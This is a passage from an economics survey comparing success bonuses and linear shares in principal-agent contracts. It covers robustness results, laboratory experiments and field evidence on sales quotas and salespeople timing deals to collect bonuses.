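The general result comes from Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*. In their model the agent works, privately sees a provisional output and can then exchange it for any gamble with the same average. A portfolio manager can do this late in a disappointing year by buying riskier assets. The principal sees only the final output, and higher output is better evidence of effort. If both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has limited liability, an affine contract is optimal. The argument has three steps:

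1. For each provisional output, find the most the agent can earn on average by gambling. Plotted against output, these amounts form a curve that never bends upward.
2. The principal can offer that curve as the contract. The agent then gains nothing by gambling, works as hard as before and costs the same.
3. Replace the curve with a straight line that starts at the same payment for the lowest output and leaves the agent equally well off. The line pays less for low outputs and more for high ones, so the agent works at least as hard. As long as the line gives the agent less than the whole of each extra unit of output, the principal gains from the extra work.

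When the principal is risk-neutral, the affine contract is optimal, but so is the bonus of 3.5. The affine contract becomes the only optimal one if the principal dislikes risk even slightly, because gambling makes the principal's income less certain. If the agent dislikes risk, the best pay may rise more slowly at high outputs.

By the same argument, debt no longer has an advantage over equity for the entrepreneur with profits between 0 and 1. An entrepreneur who owes 0.316 and can gamble any profit into either 0 or 1 repays the debt only when the gamble succeeds. The investor then receives 31.6% of average profit, or about 0.18, which is less than the 0.28 invested. To recover the investment, the investor needs about 52% of the profit, as under equity.

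Gambles that can end in a loss cost the principal more. Suppose the agent in the 0, 1, 7 example could gamble down to −1. Pay cannot fall below zero, so a commission that discourages every gamble has to start at −1. A 50% commission then pays 0.5 for producing nothing. The principal keeps 2.5 from hard work at 50% and 2.75 from moderate work at 25%, so the principal chooses moderate work. Barron and colleagues find that the best level of effort shrinks toward zero as the possible losses grow without limit.

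If gambling is costly, the best contract lies between a bonus and a share. Suppose each gamble costs the agent 0.2. The principal can pay 0.27 for an output of 1 and 3.27 for an output of 7. A gamble would raise the agent's average pay from 0.27 to 0.47, which only covers its cost, so the agent has no reason to gamble. The principal keeps 3.23 on average. Barron and colleagues find the same pattern when riskier gambles cost more: pay rises faster at high outputs, and the contract approaches a straight line as the cost of gambling falls to zero. They also show that choosing when to record output works like gambling. If pay rises faster and faster with output, a salesperson gains by bunching sales into a short period.

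### Actions the principal has never heard of

Gambling is only one action the principal may have overlooked. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) supposes that the principal knows some of the agent's actions and their costs, but that the agent may have any other actions too. The principal doesn't know how likely these other actions are and judges each contract by its guarantee, the least it can yield whatever actions the agent has. Holmström and Milgrom had suspected in 1987 that linear pay is popular because it is robust, and that no model built on known probabilities could show this convincingly.

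In Carroll's example, the agent receives a third of output and has a known action that would earn them 400 after costs. Any unknown action they prefer must pay them at least 400. The principal receives twice what the agent receives, so the principal is guaranteed at least 800. In general, if the agent can earn U from known actions under a share α, the principal is guaranteed at least U(1 − α)/α.

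The success-only contract does badly on this test. Suppose the agent in the 0, 1, 7 example also has an effortless action that produces 7 one time in six and nothing otherwise. With the bonus of 3, this action earns the agent 0.5 on average, as much as hard work. If the agent takes it, the principal keeps 4 one time in six, or 0.67 on average.

Under a share α, the agent can earn 6α − 2 from hard work, so the employer is guaranteed a profit of (1 − α)(6 − 2/α). This guarantee is highest, at 1.07, when the share is about 57.7%. At that share, the worst unknown action for the employer takes no effort and produces an average output of 2.54.

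Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best share of the output. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Let wᵢ be the payment for output yᵢ under a given contract, and let U be the most the agent can earn from known actions under that contract, after costs.

1. Look for numbers λ ≥ 0 and μ such that yᵢ − wᵢ ≥ λwᵢ + μ for every output. The principal's gain is then always at least λ times the agent's pay, plus μ. The agent only takes actions that pay at least U on average, so the principal earns at least λU + μ.
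2. Finding the worst action for the principal is a linear program. Every linear program has a companion problem with the same solution value, and here the companion is to choose λ and μ so that λU + μ is as large as possible. The best λ and μ therefore give the guarantee exactly.
3. Raise each payment until the inequality in step 1 becomes an equality. The new payment is (yᵢ − μ)/(1 + λ), which is affine in output. No payment has fallen, so the agent can still earn at least U, and the principal's guarantee is still at least λU + μ.
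4. At an output of zero, step 1 requires μ to be zero or negative, so the new contract has base pay of −μ/(1 + λ), which is zero or more. Removing it changes none of the agent's choices and saves the principal money. This leaves a share of 1/(1 + λ).

For the bonus of 3, U is 0.5, λ is 4/3 and μ is 0, which gives the guarantee of 0.67. Step 3 raises the payment for an output of 1 from 0 to 0.43, which turns the contract into a 43% share. The agent can now earn 0.71 from moderate work, so the guarantee rises to 4/3 × 0.71 = 0.95.

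Paying for an output of 1 wasted money when the principal knew every action. It helps the principal when the agent may have actions the principal doesn't know about, because it raises what the agent can earn from known work and so makes bad alternatives less tempting.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, notes that Hurwicz and Shapiro justified shares by a worst case before Carroll did. They considered agents whose effort has a quadratic cost of unknown size, and compared the principal's profit with the first best. In the earlier project with effort cost p², for example, the best bonus was half the value of success, and it earned the principal half of the first-best surplus. If effort costs kp² instead, the same bonus still earns half of the first-best surplus for any k, as long as success never becomes certain.

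### When the principal knows only averages

Dütting and colleagues prove that a share also has the best guarantee when the principal knows only what each action costs and produces on average. Zuo (2026) gives a simple argument in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*. Every average output could come from a mix of the lowest and highest outputs alone. If all actions worked this way, any contract would have the same effect as the straight line through its payments for those two outputs. What the principal earns from the line depends only on the average outputs, so the line's worst case is at least as good as the original contract's. Removing any base pay then leaves a share.

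In the 0, 1, 7 example, this worst case for the bonus of 3 gives the principal 2.29, the same as gambling. The bonus of 3.5 does worse than before. If moderate work produces only 0 or 7 while hard work keeps its original probabilities, the agent earns 1 from moderate work and 0.92 from hard work, so the agent chooses moderate work and the principal keeps only 2. The table compares the contracts, and its last two columns show guarantees.

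| Contract | Original example | Agent can also gamble | Only averages known | Any other action possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3 for an output of 7 | 3.50 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.67 |
| Bonus of 3.5 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Bonus of 4.1 | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.00 |
| Share of 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of 57.7% | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

When every other action is possible, the bonus of 4.1 has the best guarantee of any bonus for the top grade. The best share, 57.7%, improves on that guarantee by only 0.07, and in the original example it earns the employer almost 1 less than the bonus of 3. The 50% share looks like the better compromise.

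Zuo extends the result to several tasks, where the best guarantee comes from a separate rate of pay for each task. The joint bonus of 4.17 for two tasks can fail because the principal may not know how often both succeed together. Each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works on it and 0.4 if not. If neglected tasks always succeed or fail together, an idle agent collects the bonus 40% of the time and earns 1.67 on average. If successes overlap as little as possible when the agent works on both tasks, the agent collects it 60% of the time and earns only 0.5 on average after the cost of effort. If both are true, the agent idles. Paying 2.5 per success costs more when the tasks are independent, but it motivates work however the results are linked.

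### Learning a contract by trial and error

A share is also easier to find by experiment, according to the learning results mentioned earlier. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues attribute those results to Zhu and colleagues. If no output or payment exceeds 1, then, ignoring constant factors, the shortfall after a million rounds is roughly 0.01 per round for shares and at least 0.18 for general contracts with six outcomes.

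The difference comes from what happens when the principal pays slightly too much. In the 0, 1, 7 example, a 51% share still motivates hard work and leaves the principal 2.94, while a 49% share leads to moderate work and leaves only 2.04. The principal therefore loses little by offering a slightly larger share than necessary. This holds for shares in general, because a larger share never leads the agent to choose an action with lower average output.

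A bonus for the top grade is also a single number, and in this example the principal could learn it just as safely. But in other cases a larger bonus can push the agent toward an action that reaches the top grade more often and produces less on average. If the contract sets a separate payment for each outcome, many different small errors can cause large losses.

The problem may be less severe in practice than the bad result for general contracts suggests. According to the survey, that result requires the number of actions available to the agent to grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Principals can learn faster when the agent has few actions, or when more effort makes high outputs more likely at a diminishing rate.

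### What worst-case reasoning assumes

Carroll's criterion treats the unknown action as if an opponent had chosen it after reading the contract, which can make the principal worry about very specific threats. An effortless action with a 1-in-6 chance of producing 7 defeats the bonus of 3 only because it earns the agent exactly as much as hard work. If that action were the only surprise, a bonus of 3.01 would restore hard work and leave the principal 3.49. But the new bonus still guarantees only 0.67, because a slightly different action is now the worst case. A principal who has some idea which surprises are likely may reasonably prefer the bonus.

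Barron and colleagues work with ordinary probabilities instead of a worst case. They point out that Carroll's unknown actions may let the agent remove risk as well as add it, whereas output in their own model carries some risk that nobody can remove. Their argument for shares is narrower but easier to check, since a principal can often tell whether an agent is able to gamble.

Another objection is that the principal might do better by choosing the share at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that this raises the guarantee whenever the best single share is above zero. The agent sees the drawn share before choosing an action.

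Kambhampati and colleagues find that the best lottery draws a share for the worker between zero and a limit a, and the probability that the share is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − a). In the 0, 1, 7 example, the limit is about 69.5% and the average share is about 41%. This lottery guarantees the employer 1.83, compared with 1.07 for the best single share.

Randomizing the share helps because an action that hurts the principal under one share may be good for them under another. The worst action for the principal under a fixed 57.7% share takes no effort and produces 2.54 on average. An agent who drew a 10% share would also take that action, and the principal would keep 2.28.

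A lottery over shares can guarantee the employer much more than a single share. If the only known action produces 1 on average and costs 0.5, the best single share guarantees 0.086 and the best lottery guarantees 0.187. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio of the two guarantees grows without limit as the cost approaches the output. Every contract in the best lottery is still a share, so this objection is about which share to offer, not whether to offer one. The lottery helps only if the actions available to the agent do not depend on the share drawn. If they could, Carroll's single share would again be best.

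Other assumptions about what the principal knows favor contracts other than a share of output. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, study an agent who sees a random shock to output before choosing effort. The principal knows only the shock's average, which is zero, and its lowest possible value. Suppose an effort of x costs x²/2 and adds x to output, and the shock is never below −0.1.

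The best contract of the form α × (output + 0.1) sets α at 45% and guarantees 0.20. Paying 90% of output above 0.35, and nothing below that, guarantees 0.405. Both contracts motivate the same effort after any shock, but the second pays nothing for low outputs that a working agent never produces. If the principal also knows the highest possible shock, a contract that motivates the same effort after every shock is no longer optimal.

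### When the principal has past results

In Carroll's model, the principal knows what some actions cost the agent, but most employers know only how their workers responded to earlier pay. In *Robust Contracts*, Antic and Georgiadis (2022) assume that the principal has seen the results of one or more earlier contracts and knows nothing about costs beyond what the agent's choices reveal.

They prove that a principal who has tried only one earlier contract should keep it. Suppose the principal has offered the bonus of 3 and seen an output of 7 five times out of six. The contract then guarantees 3.5, because the agent preferred hard work to every other available action, including those the principal has never heard of. If the principal cut the average pay of 2.5, the agent might stop working, since hard work might cost almost 2.5. If the principal raised it, the agent might do the same work for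 more money.

A share becomes better if the principal also knows that hard work costs the agent little, which in this example means less than about 0.33. If the principal knows the cost is at most 0.3, a 22% share would guarantee 3.62.

When there are two earlier contracts, the best new one is sometimes a mixture of one of them and a 100% share. If both earlier contracts were shares, the principal should keep the more profitable one. Antic and Georgiadis also apply their method to an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, in which people earned money for pressing keys under seven pay schemes. Whichever schemes they treated as already known, the most profitable known scheme had the best guarantee.

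This is a good reason to be cautious about changing a pay scheme that works, whether a bonus or a share. But the argument assumes that all agents are alike and that the principal has enough data to know how likely each output is.

### Minimizing regret

A principal may care more about the worst regret than about the worst profit, as in the earlier problem of experts with unknown sources. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) studies a principal who knows the chances of each outcome but only a range for the agent's costs. Regret is the gap between the principal's profit and the best profit possible under the true costs. Shares alone can't achieve the smallest worst-case regret, but adding a small share to another contract can.

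Suppose hard work in the 0, 1, 7 example may cost up to 2.02 instead of 2. With a bonus of 3, the agent would then choose moderate work, and the principal's gain would fall from 3.5 to 2.5. The principal can prevent this by adding a small fraction of its own profit to each payment. If the fraction is 2%, the agent receives 0.02 for an output of 1 and 3.08 for an output of 7. The agent works hard again, and the principal keeps 3.43.

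Raising the bonus to 3.06 would be slightly cheaper in this case, but the remedy works for any contract, even when the principal does not know which costs are wrong. If every cost may be wrong by up to δ and the principal gives away a fraction ρ of profit, the agent switches only to actions that reduce profit, before the giveaway, by at most 2δ/ρ. A larger ρ limits this loss but gives away more profit. With the best choice of ρ, the total loss grows with the square root of δ, and Bernasconi and colleagues show that no contract, lottery or menu can do better in general.

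### Fund managers who choose their own risk

Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, find that a fixed bonus for beating a threshold can be optimal even for fund managers, who seem poor candidates for a bonus because they can easily change the risk they take. In their model, the average return is highest at one level of risk and falls as the manager moves away from it in either direction.

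Suppose research costs the manager 0.5 and gives access to three portfolios:

| Portfolio | Range of returns, all equally likely | Average return | Chance of at least 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4 to 6 | 5 | 40% |
| Medium risk | 3.2 to 7.2 | 5.2 | 50% |
| High risk | 0 to 10 | 5 | 48% |

A manager who does no research can only buy a safe asset that returns 4. A bonus of 1 for a return of at least 5.2 makes the medium portfolio the manager's best choice. The bonus pays 0.5 on average, which just covers the cost of research, so the investor gets the first best and keeps 4.7. A share of the return would have to be about 42% to motivate research, because the manager could earn the same share of 4 without doing any. That share would cost the investor 2.17 and leave 3.03, less than the safe asset returns.

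If managers can buy risky portfolios without doing research, they sometimes earn the bonus by luck. The investor must then leave the manager a rent, and the manager usually takes too much or too little risk. A bonus is still among the best contracts if the first-order shortcut is valid.

A higher threshold hurts an idle manager more than a diligent one, which is a reason to raise it. But it also leads both to take more risk, which makes them harder to tell apart. If changing the portfolio's risk sharply reduces the average return, the first effect is stronger, and the investor sets a high threshold that leads to too much risk. If changing the risk reduces the average return only slightly, the investor sets a low threshold, and the manager is too cautious.

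Palomino and Prat differ from Barron and colleagues mainly in how much expected return a manager loses by taking risk. In the example, a manager who could gamble without lowering the expected return would turn the safe return of 4 into a 77% chance of 5.2 and usually collect the bonus without doing any research.

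## Success bonuses and sales quotas in experiments and in firms

The models so far assume that principals can work out the right bonus, that agents respond to small differences in pay, and that neither side minds an unequal split. Researchers can test these assumptions in the laboratory, where they set the cost of effort and the chance of success themselves. Company records cover real salespeople and real money, but they don't show researchers or employers how much effort the salespeople made.

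### Bargaining over hidden effort

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, report an experiment in which 754 students in Cologne each played once, in pairs. The principal receives 26 from a success and 14 from a failure. An agent who works bears a cost of 4 and succeeds five times in six, while an agent who idles always fails. The pair bargain over a payment for each result, and each player gets 5 if they reach no agreement. Working is worthwhile for the agent only if the payment for success is at least 4.8 higher than the payment for failure.

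In the version of the experiment with hidden effort and no chat, 43 of 46 pairs signed a contract. In 32 of those contracts, the gap between the payments for success and failure was large enough to make working worthwhile for the agent, and 27 of the 32 agents worked. Of the 11 agents with a smaller gap, 10 did not work. When the contract had to pay the same for success and failure, only 3 of 47 pairs ended with a working agent.

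Agents therefore respond to the incentive constraint much as the theory predicts, but fewer of them worked when effort was hidden. Without chat, the agent worked in 61% of pairs when effort was hidden and in 81% when the contract could specify it. With free chat, these figures rose to 81% and 87%. Hoppe and Schmitz think chat helped because an agent could reassure a doubtful principal by explaining that the contract made work worthwhile.

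The experiment does not test whether failure should pay nothing, because its rules excluded any contract that could cause a player a loss. The payment for failure therefore had to be at least 4 to cover the cost of work. The most common contract without chat paid 7 for failure and 15 for success. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that principals liked the 7 because it splits the 14 equally if the agent idles.

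The experiment also does not show what limited liability costs a principal. The two sides had about equal bargaining power, and the agent's outside option of 5 was high enough that the floor on pay did not matter. A principal with all the power could have paid 4 for failure and 10 for success, which leaves a working agent exactly 5. With only two outcomes, the choice between a bonus and a share hardly arises. A plain 50% share would have paid 7 for failure and 13 for success, enough to motivate work.

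### One bonus for two successes, or a share

A sharper comparison needs at least three outcomes. In *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory: A laboratory experiment*, Nieken and Schmitz (2012) paired each of 179 principals with one agent for a two-period project. Working costs the agent 20 per period and always succeeds, while idling succeeds half the time. Each success earns the principal 70.

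The principal chose one of eight contracts. Four paid a bonus for each success, which is a share of the output (a bonus of 40 is a 57% share). The other four paid a bonus only if the agent succeeded in both periods. In theory, the cheapest contract of the first type that motivates work throughout pays 40 per success and leaves the principal 60. The cheapest of the second type pays 60 for two successes and leaves the principal 80.

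| Contract | Principals who chose it | Agents who worked in period 1 | Predicted profit | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per success | 15 | 7% | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| 30 per success | 12 | 17% | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| 35 per success | 16 | 19% | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 40 per success | 13 | 46% | 60.0 | 46.2 |
| 50 for both | 36 | 28% | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| 60 for both | 22 | 73% | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| 70 for both | 40 | 95% | 70.0 | 68.3 |
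| 80 for both | 25 | 84% | 60.0 | 56.4 |

About 69% of principals chose a joint bonus, and it earned more than a share of the output that paid the same total for two successes. As the theory predicts, agents usually gave up after a first failure. Under a joint bonus, only 2 of 25 agents worked in the second period after a first failure, compared with 77 of 98 after a first success.

Most principals nonetheless did not choose the most profitable contract. The most common choice was a bonus of 70, half of what two successes bring in, and many principals explained afterwards that half was fair. A bonus of 60 leaves the agent exactly indifferent between working and idling in the first period, and six of the 22 agents idled. At 70, almost all agents worked, so the principal's average profit was only about 5% lower.

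This is the most direct laboratory evidence here that success-only pay can beat a share, but the design helped the bonus in two ways. It fixed pay for failure at zero, so principals could not mistakenly set it higher. Work also always succeeded, so an agent who worked could not lose the joint bonus to bad luck. Since all 179 offers led to an effort choice, the experiment provides no evidence about offers that agents would refuse.

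### Offers that leave the agent too little

In the experiment in *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt 2007), agents could refuse a contract. Students in Munich played ten rounds, each with a new partner. An agent chose an effort from 1 to 10, and each unit earned the principal 10. According to the 2005 working paper, which gives the full design, the principal could pay 10 for a check that caught shirkers one time in three, and could fine those caught at most 13. Such a contract can enforce an effort of at most 4. If both sides cared only about money, the principal would offer a wage of 4, leave the agent nothing after the cost of effort, and keep 26.

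Real principals did much worse. Even those whose demands were low enough for the fine to enforce earned only 8.6 on average. Agents turned down a quarter of the wage offers below 10, and about a quarter of the agents who accepted an enforceable contract shirked anyway.

With ten tasks, the cheapest joint bonus left the agent a rent of 0.01 on work that cost 10. Many real people would probably refuse such a contract or stop trying, so part of the saving from linking tasks may not be achieved in practice. This risk is smaller for a single project, because hidden effort already forces the principal to leave the agent some rent.

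When Fehr and colleagues let principals announce an unenforceable bonus, the principals earned 27 on average from these contracts, whereas they lost 9 on average from the enforceable ones. From the sixth round on, roughly nine in ten offers included an unenforceable bonus. A purely selfish principal would never pay one, but many principals did. The average bonus was about 10 on top of a wage of about 15, and bonuses rose from nothing for the lowest efforts to close to 30 for the highest.

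The experiment's results fit the assumption of self-interest poorly. The experiment does not test hidden effort, because the principal could see the effort before deciding on the bonus. It therefore provides little evidence about bonuses for results that depend partly on luck. A voluntary bonus may work much less well when the principal can blame laziness for a bad result caused by luck.

Fairness can also be a reason to choose a share. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose between a revenue share, a bonus and a contract based on trust. A large majority chose the share, which was also the most efficient contract, and the two sides earned fairly similar amounts. In the models, neither party cares what the other earns, so fairness gives no reason to choose a share.

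### Why a firm would set a quota

Many salespeople have a sales target, or quota, for a quarter or a year and receive a lump sum for reaching it. Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, shows that such a bonus can be the best possible contract for a salesperson with limited liability and job-specific skills.

Suppose a salesperson sells 96 units on average without effort and can add x units to that average at a cost of $12.50 × x². Actual sales vary around the average by luck, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 units. The company wants four extra units, which cost the salesperson $200. The marginal cost at that level is $100 per unit, so pay has to make one more unit of average sales worth $100 to the salesperson.

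A commission of $100 on every unit pays even for the 96 units that need no effort. A bonus of about $3,300 for reaching a quota of 108 units gives the same incentive, because one more unit of average sales raises the chance of reaching the quota by about 3 percentage points.

| Contract | Chance of earning it | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for every unit | Almost certain | $10,000 |
| $200 for each unit above 100 | 50% | $638 |
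| $2,005 for at least 100 units | 50% | $1,003 |
| $3,306 for at least 108 units | 16% | $525 |
| $6,177 for at least 112 units | 7% | $413 |

The average cost of the incentive is $100 divided by the hazard rate at the quota, so the company should set the quota where the hazard rate peaks. The hazard rate is the chance that sales stop at the quota if they reach it. This rule uses Poblete and Spulber's critical ratio again, but Oyer lets pay jump by more than the value of the extra sale, so the best contract is a lump sum instead of debt.

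The hazard rate of a bell curve never peaks. *Impact of Inventory on Quota-Bonus Contracts with Rent Sharing* (Dai and Jerath, 2016) restates Oyer's result that no best quota exists in this case, because the firm always gains by raising the quota, up to a level that nobody can reach. The uniform and exponential distributions have the same problem, which limits how well the theory explains why quotas are so common.

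Dai and Jerath's solution relies on limited stock. A company with only 110 units to sell cannot observe demand beyond 110, so it sets the quota there and pays the bonus when the stock sells out. A company that also chooses its stock should buy enough that the chance of selling out equals the unit cost divided by the price. If a unit costs $40 and sells for $100, the salesperson should earn the bonus 40% of the time. The argument suits office furniture better than software, because software doesn't run out.

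*An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* objects that Oyer used the first-order shortcut without saying when it is valid. Its counterexample, in which the shortcut misses the quota bonus, fits Oyer's model. Output is the agent's effort a plus a random amount that averages 1 and is never negative, effort costs a²/2, and the agent's next best option is worth 1. With a bonus of 1.5 for an output of at least 1, the agent chooses the first-best effort of 1 and the principal keeps 0.5, only about 8% more than the 0.464 from the best share.

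### Gaming the deadline

In all these models the salesperson chooses effort once, and output arrives once. A real salesperson sees how the quarter is going and can often decide when an order counts. Oyer finds in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. In many industries prices also fall toward the end of the fiscal year, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern.

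The year-end peak in revenue is consistent with salespeople chasing a bonus, but a firm's total revenue cannot show whether they worked harder in the last weeks or pulled forward orders from the following year. The data also do not include a comparison with firms that pay a plain commission for similar work.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studies individual deals at a large software vendor. According to Kwak (2014), a former software executive who describes the study in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data cover nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about $350,000 each. The vendor paid a commission rate that rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. A blog summary of Larkin's work, *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), describes a typical scale rising from 2% on $100,000 of sales to 5% on $500,000, 8% on $1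 million and 25% on $8 million.

Suppose the highest of those rates that a salesperson reaches applies to all of that quarter's sales. A salesperson has closed one deal for $500,000 and has another worth $600,000 that would normally close next quarter. If the deals close in separate quarters, each earns 5%, for a total of $55,000. If the salesperson cuts the second price to $500,000 to close it this quarter, sales reach $1 million and the commission is 8%, or $80,000. The company loses $100,000 on the price and pays the salesperson $25,000 more.

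Larkin estimates that such mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. The estimate comes from comparing the discount each customer got with what the salesperson would have earned by closing the deal a quarter earlier or later. One reader of Kwak's article, who had spent 25 years in the industry, instead blamed managers who push for deals at the end of each quarter. Larkin's method probably deals with part of that objection, since such pressure should affect all salespeople, wherever they are on the commission scale.

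The theory treats output as something the agent produces, but Larkin shows that when the agent also controls its price and timing, sales bunch together. Barron and colleagues predicted this bunching when pay rises faster and faster with output. Larkin's estimate covers only the cost of the scheme. Kwak points out that the pay scale may also make people work harder, and the gain could be larger than the loss.

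Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) describes a study in which Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modeled every sales agent of a Fortune 500 contact lens manufacturer and simulated sales under other pay plans. Agents who saw no chance of making the quota had a reason to postpone their effort to the next cycle. In the simulations, removing the quotas raised the firm's profit. This result depends on how well the model predicts agents' behavior under a plan they had not yet worked under.

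Individual sales records can also favor the quota. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or Timing*, finds that lump-sum bonuses mainly make salespeople work harder, and less often lead them to shift orders between periods. This supports the assumption that a bonus increases effort, but not the claim that it does so more per dollar than a share would. The software and office-supply examples suggest that results differ partly because a person who negotiates a $350,000 contract has far more control over price and closing date than one who takes many small orders.

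In most firms, the person who sets the sales quota is also an agent. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, uses payroll data from 244 firms to study sales managers who are close to their own quota. These managers gain by keeping a weak salesperson or lowering that person's quota, even when the firm does not benefit. Benson estimates that this explains 13–15% of the quota changes and retentions among poor performers. A model with one principal, who owns the output and sets the quota, leaves out the loss from this conflict of interest.

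Some companies have decided that the gaming costs too much. In the early 2000s Oracle introduced a "one-rate" commission plan that cut the extra reward for closing big deals just before the quarter ended, according to Information Age's *Oracle joins Cisco in hockey stick assault*. A single rate like this is close to a linear contract. Cisco had already acted against end-of-quarter discounts, which its chief executive, John Chambers, blamed for damaging margins and making revenue unpredictable.

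### Bonuses for people who hate to lose

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can also explain lump-sum bonuses. Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010), in *Binary Payment Schemes*, derive them without limited liability, so there is no floor on pay. Their agent compares the payment received with every payment that seemed possible beforehand.

An agent who expects a bonus b with probability p is disappointed if it does not come and pleased if it does. Because the disappointment weighs more than the pleasure, the agent suffers a net loss of utility proportional to p(1 − p)b, and the principal has to compensate for it. On a pay scale with several steps, each step adds both a loss of this kind and an incentive. The principal therefore puts all the variable pay on the step that gives the most incentive relative to the disappointment it causes, which leaves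 two pay levels.

Both theories lead to a bonus, but they differ in ways that researchers could check:

- Where the bar sits: for each dollar of bonus, a target that people meet 95% of the time causes no more disappointment than one they meet 5% of the time. Under limited liability the easy target costs 19 times as much in average pay, so a bonus that nearly everybody earns fits loss aversion better.
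- Base pay: under loss aversion the agent would normally receive a salary as well. Under limited liability, a risk-neutral agent with poor alternatives should get nothing for failure.
- The agent's wealth: an agent who can post a large enough deposit removes the limited-liability reason for a bonus. Loss aversion does not depend on the deposit.
- Rent: limited liability leaves agents better off than in their next best job, so people should compete for such jobs and rarely quit. In Herweg and colleagues' model the bonus only makes up for effort and disappointment.

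Sales records cannot settle these points because they do not show what salespeople own or could earn elsewhere. The experiment by Nieken and Schmitz offers a small hint against loss aversion. An agent who worked in both periods was certain to receive the joint bonus, while idling was a gamble. At a bonus of 60, an agent who cared only about average pay would have been indifferent between working and idling, and a loss-averse agent should have strictly preferred to work, yet six of 22 agents idled.

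Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank tested loss aversion in a different form in a field experiment with 294 car dealerships. They randomly chose which dealerships would receive their sales bonuses in advance and have to pay them back if they missed their targets. The amounts at stake were the same in both groups. If people work harder to keep money than to earn it, advance payment should raise sales, but it lowered them by an estimated 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months. The published version, *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (2025), calls the evidence somewhat imprecise and attributes the harm partly to more gaming.

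That result counts more against the popular management advice to pay bonuses in advance than against Herweg and colleagues' model. In their model a loss means getting less than expected, and a dealer who expects to return the money half the time faces the same possible payments whether the bonus comes before or after the sales. Both groups of dealers also worked for a bonus, so the experiment does not show whether a share would have sold more cars. A cleaner test would change only the floor on pay, by letting some agents post a deposit, and record whether principals still chose a bonus.
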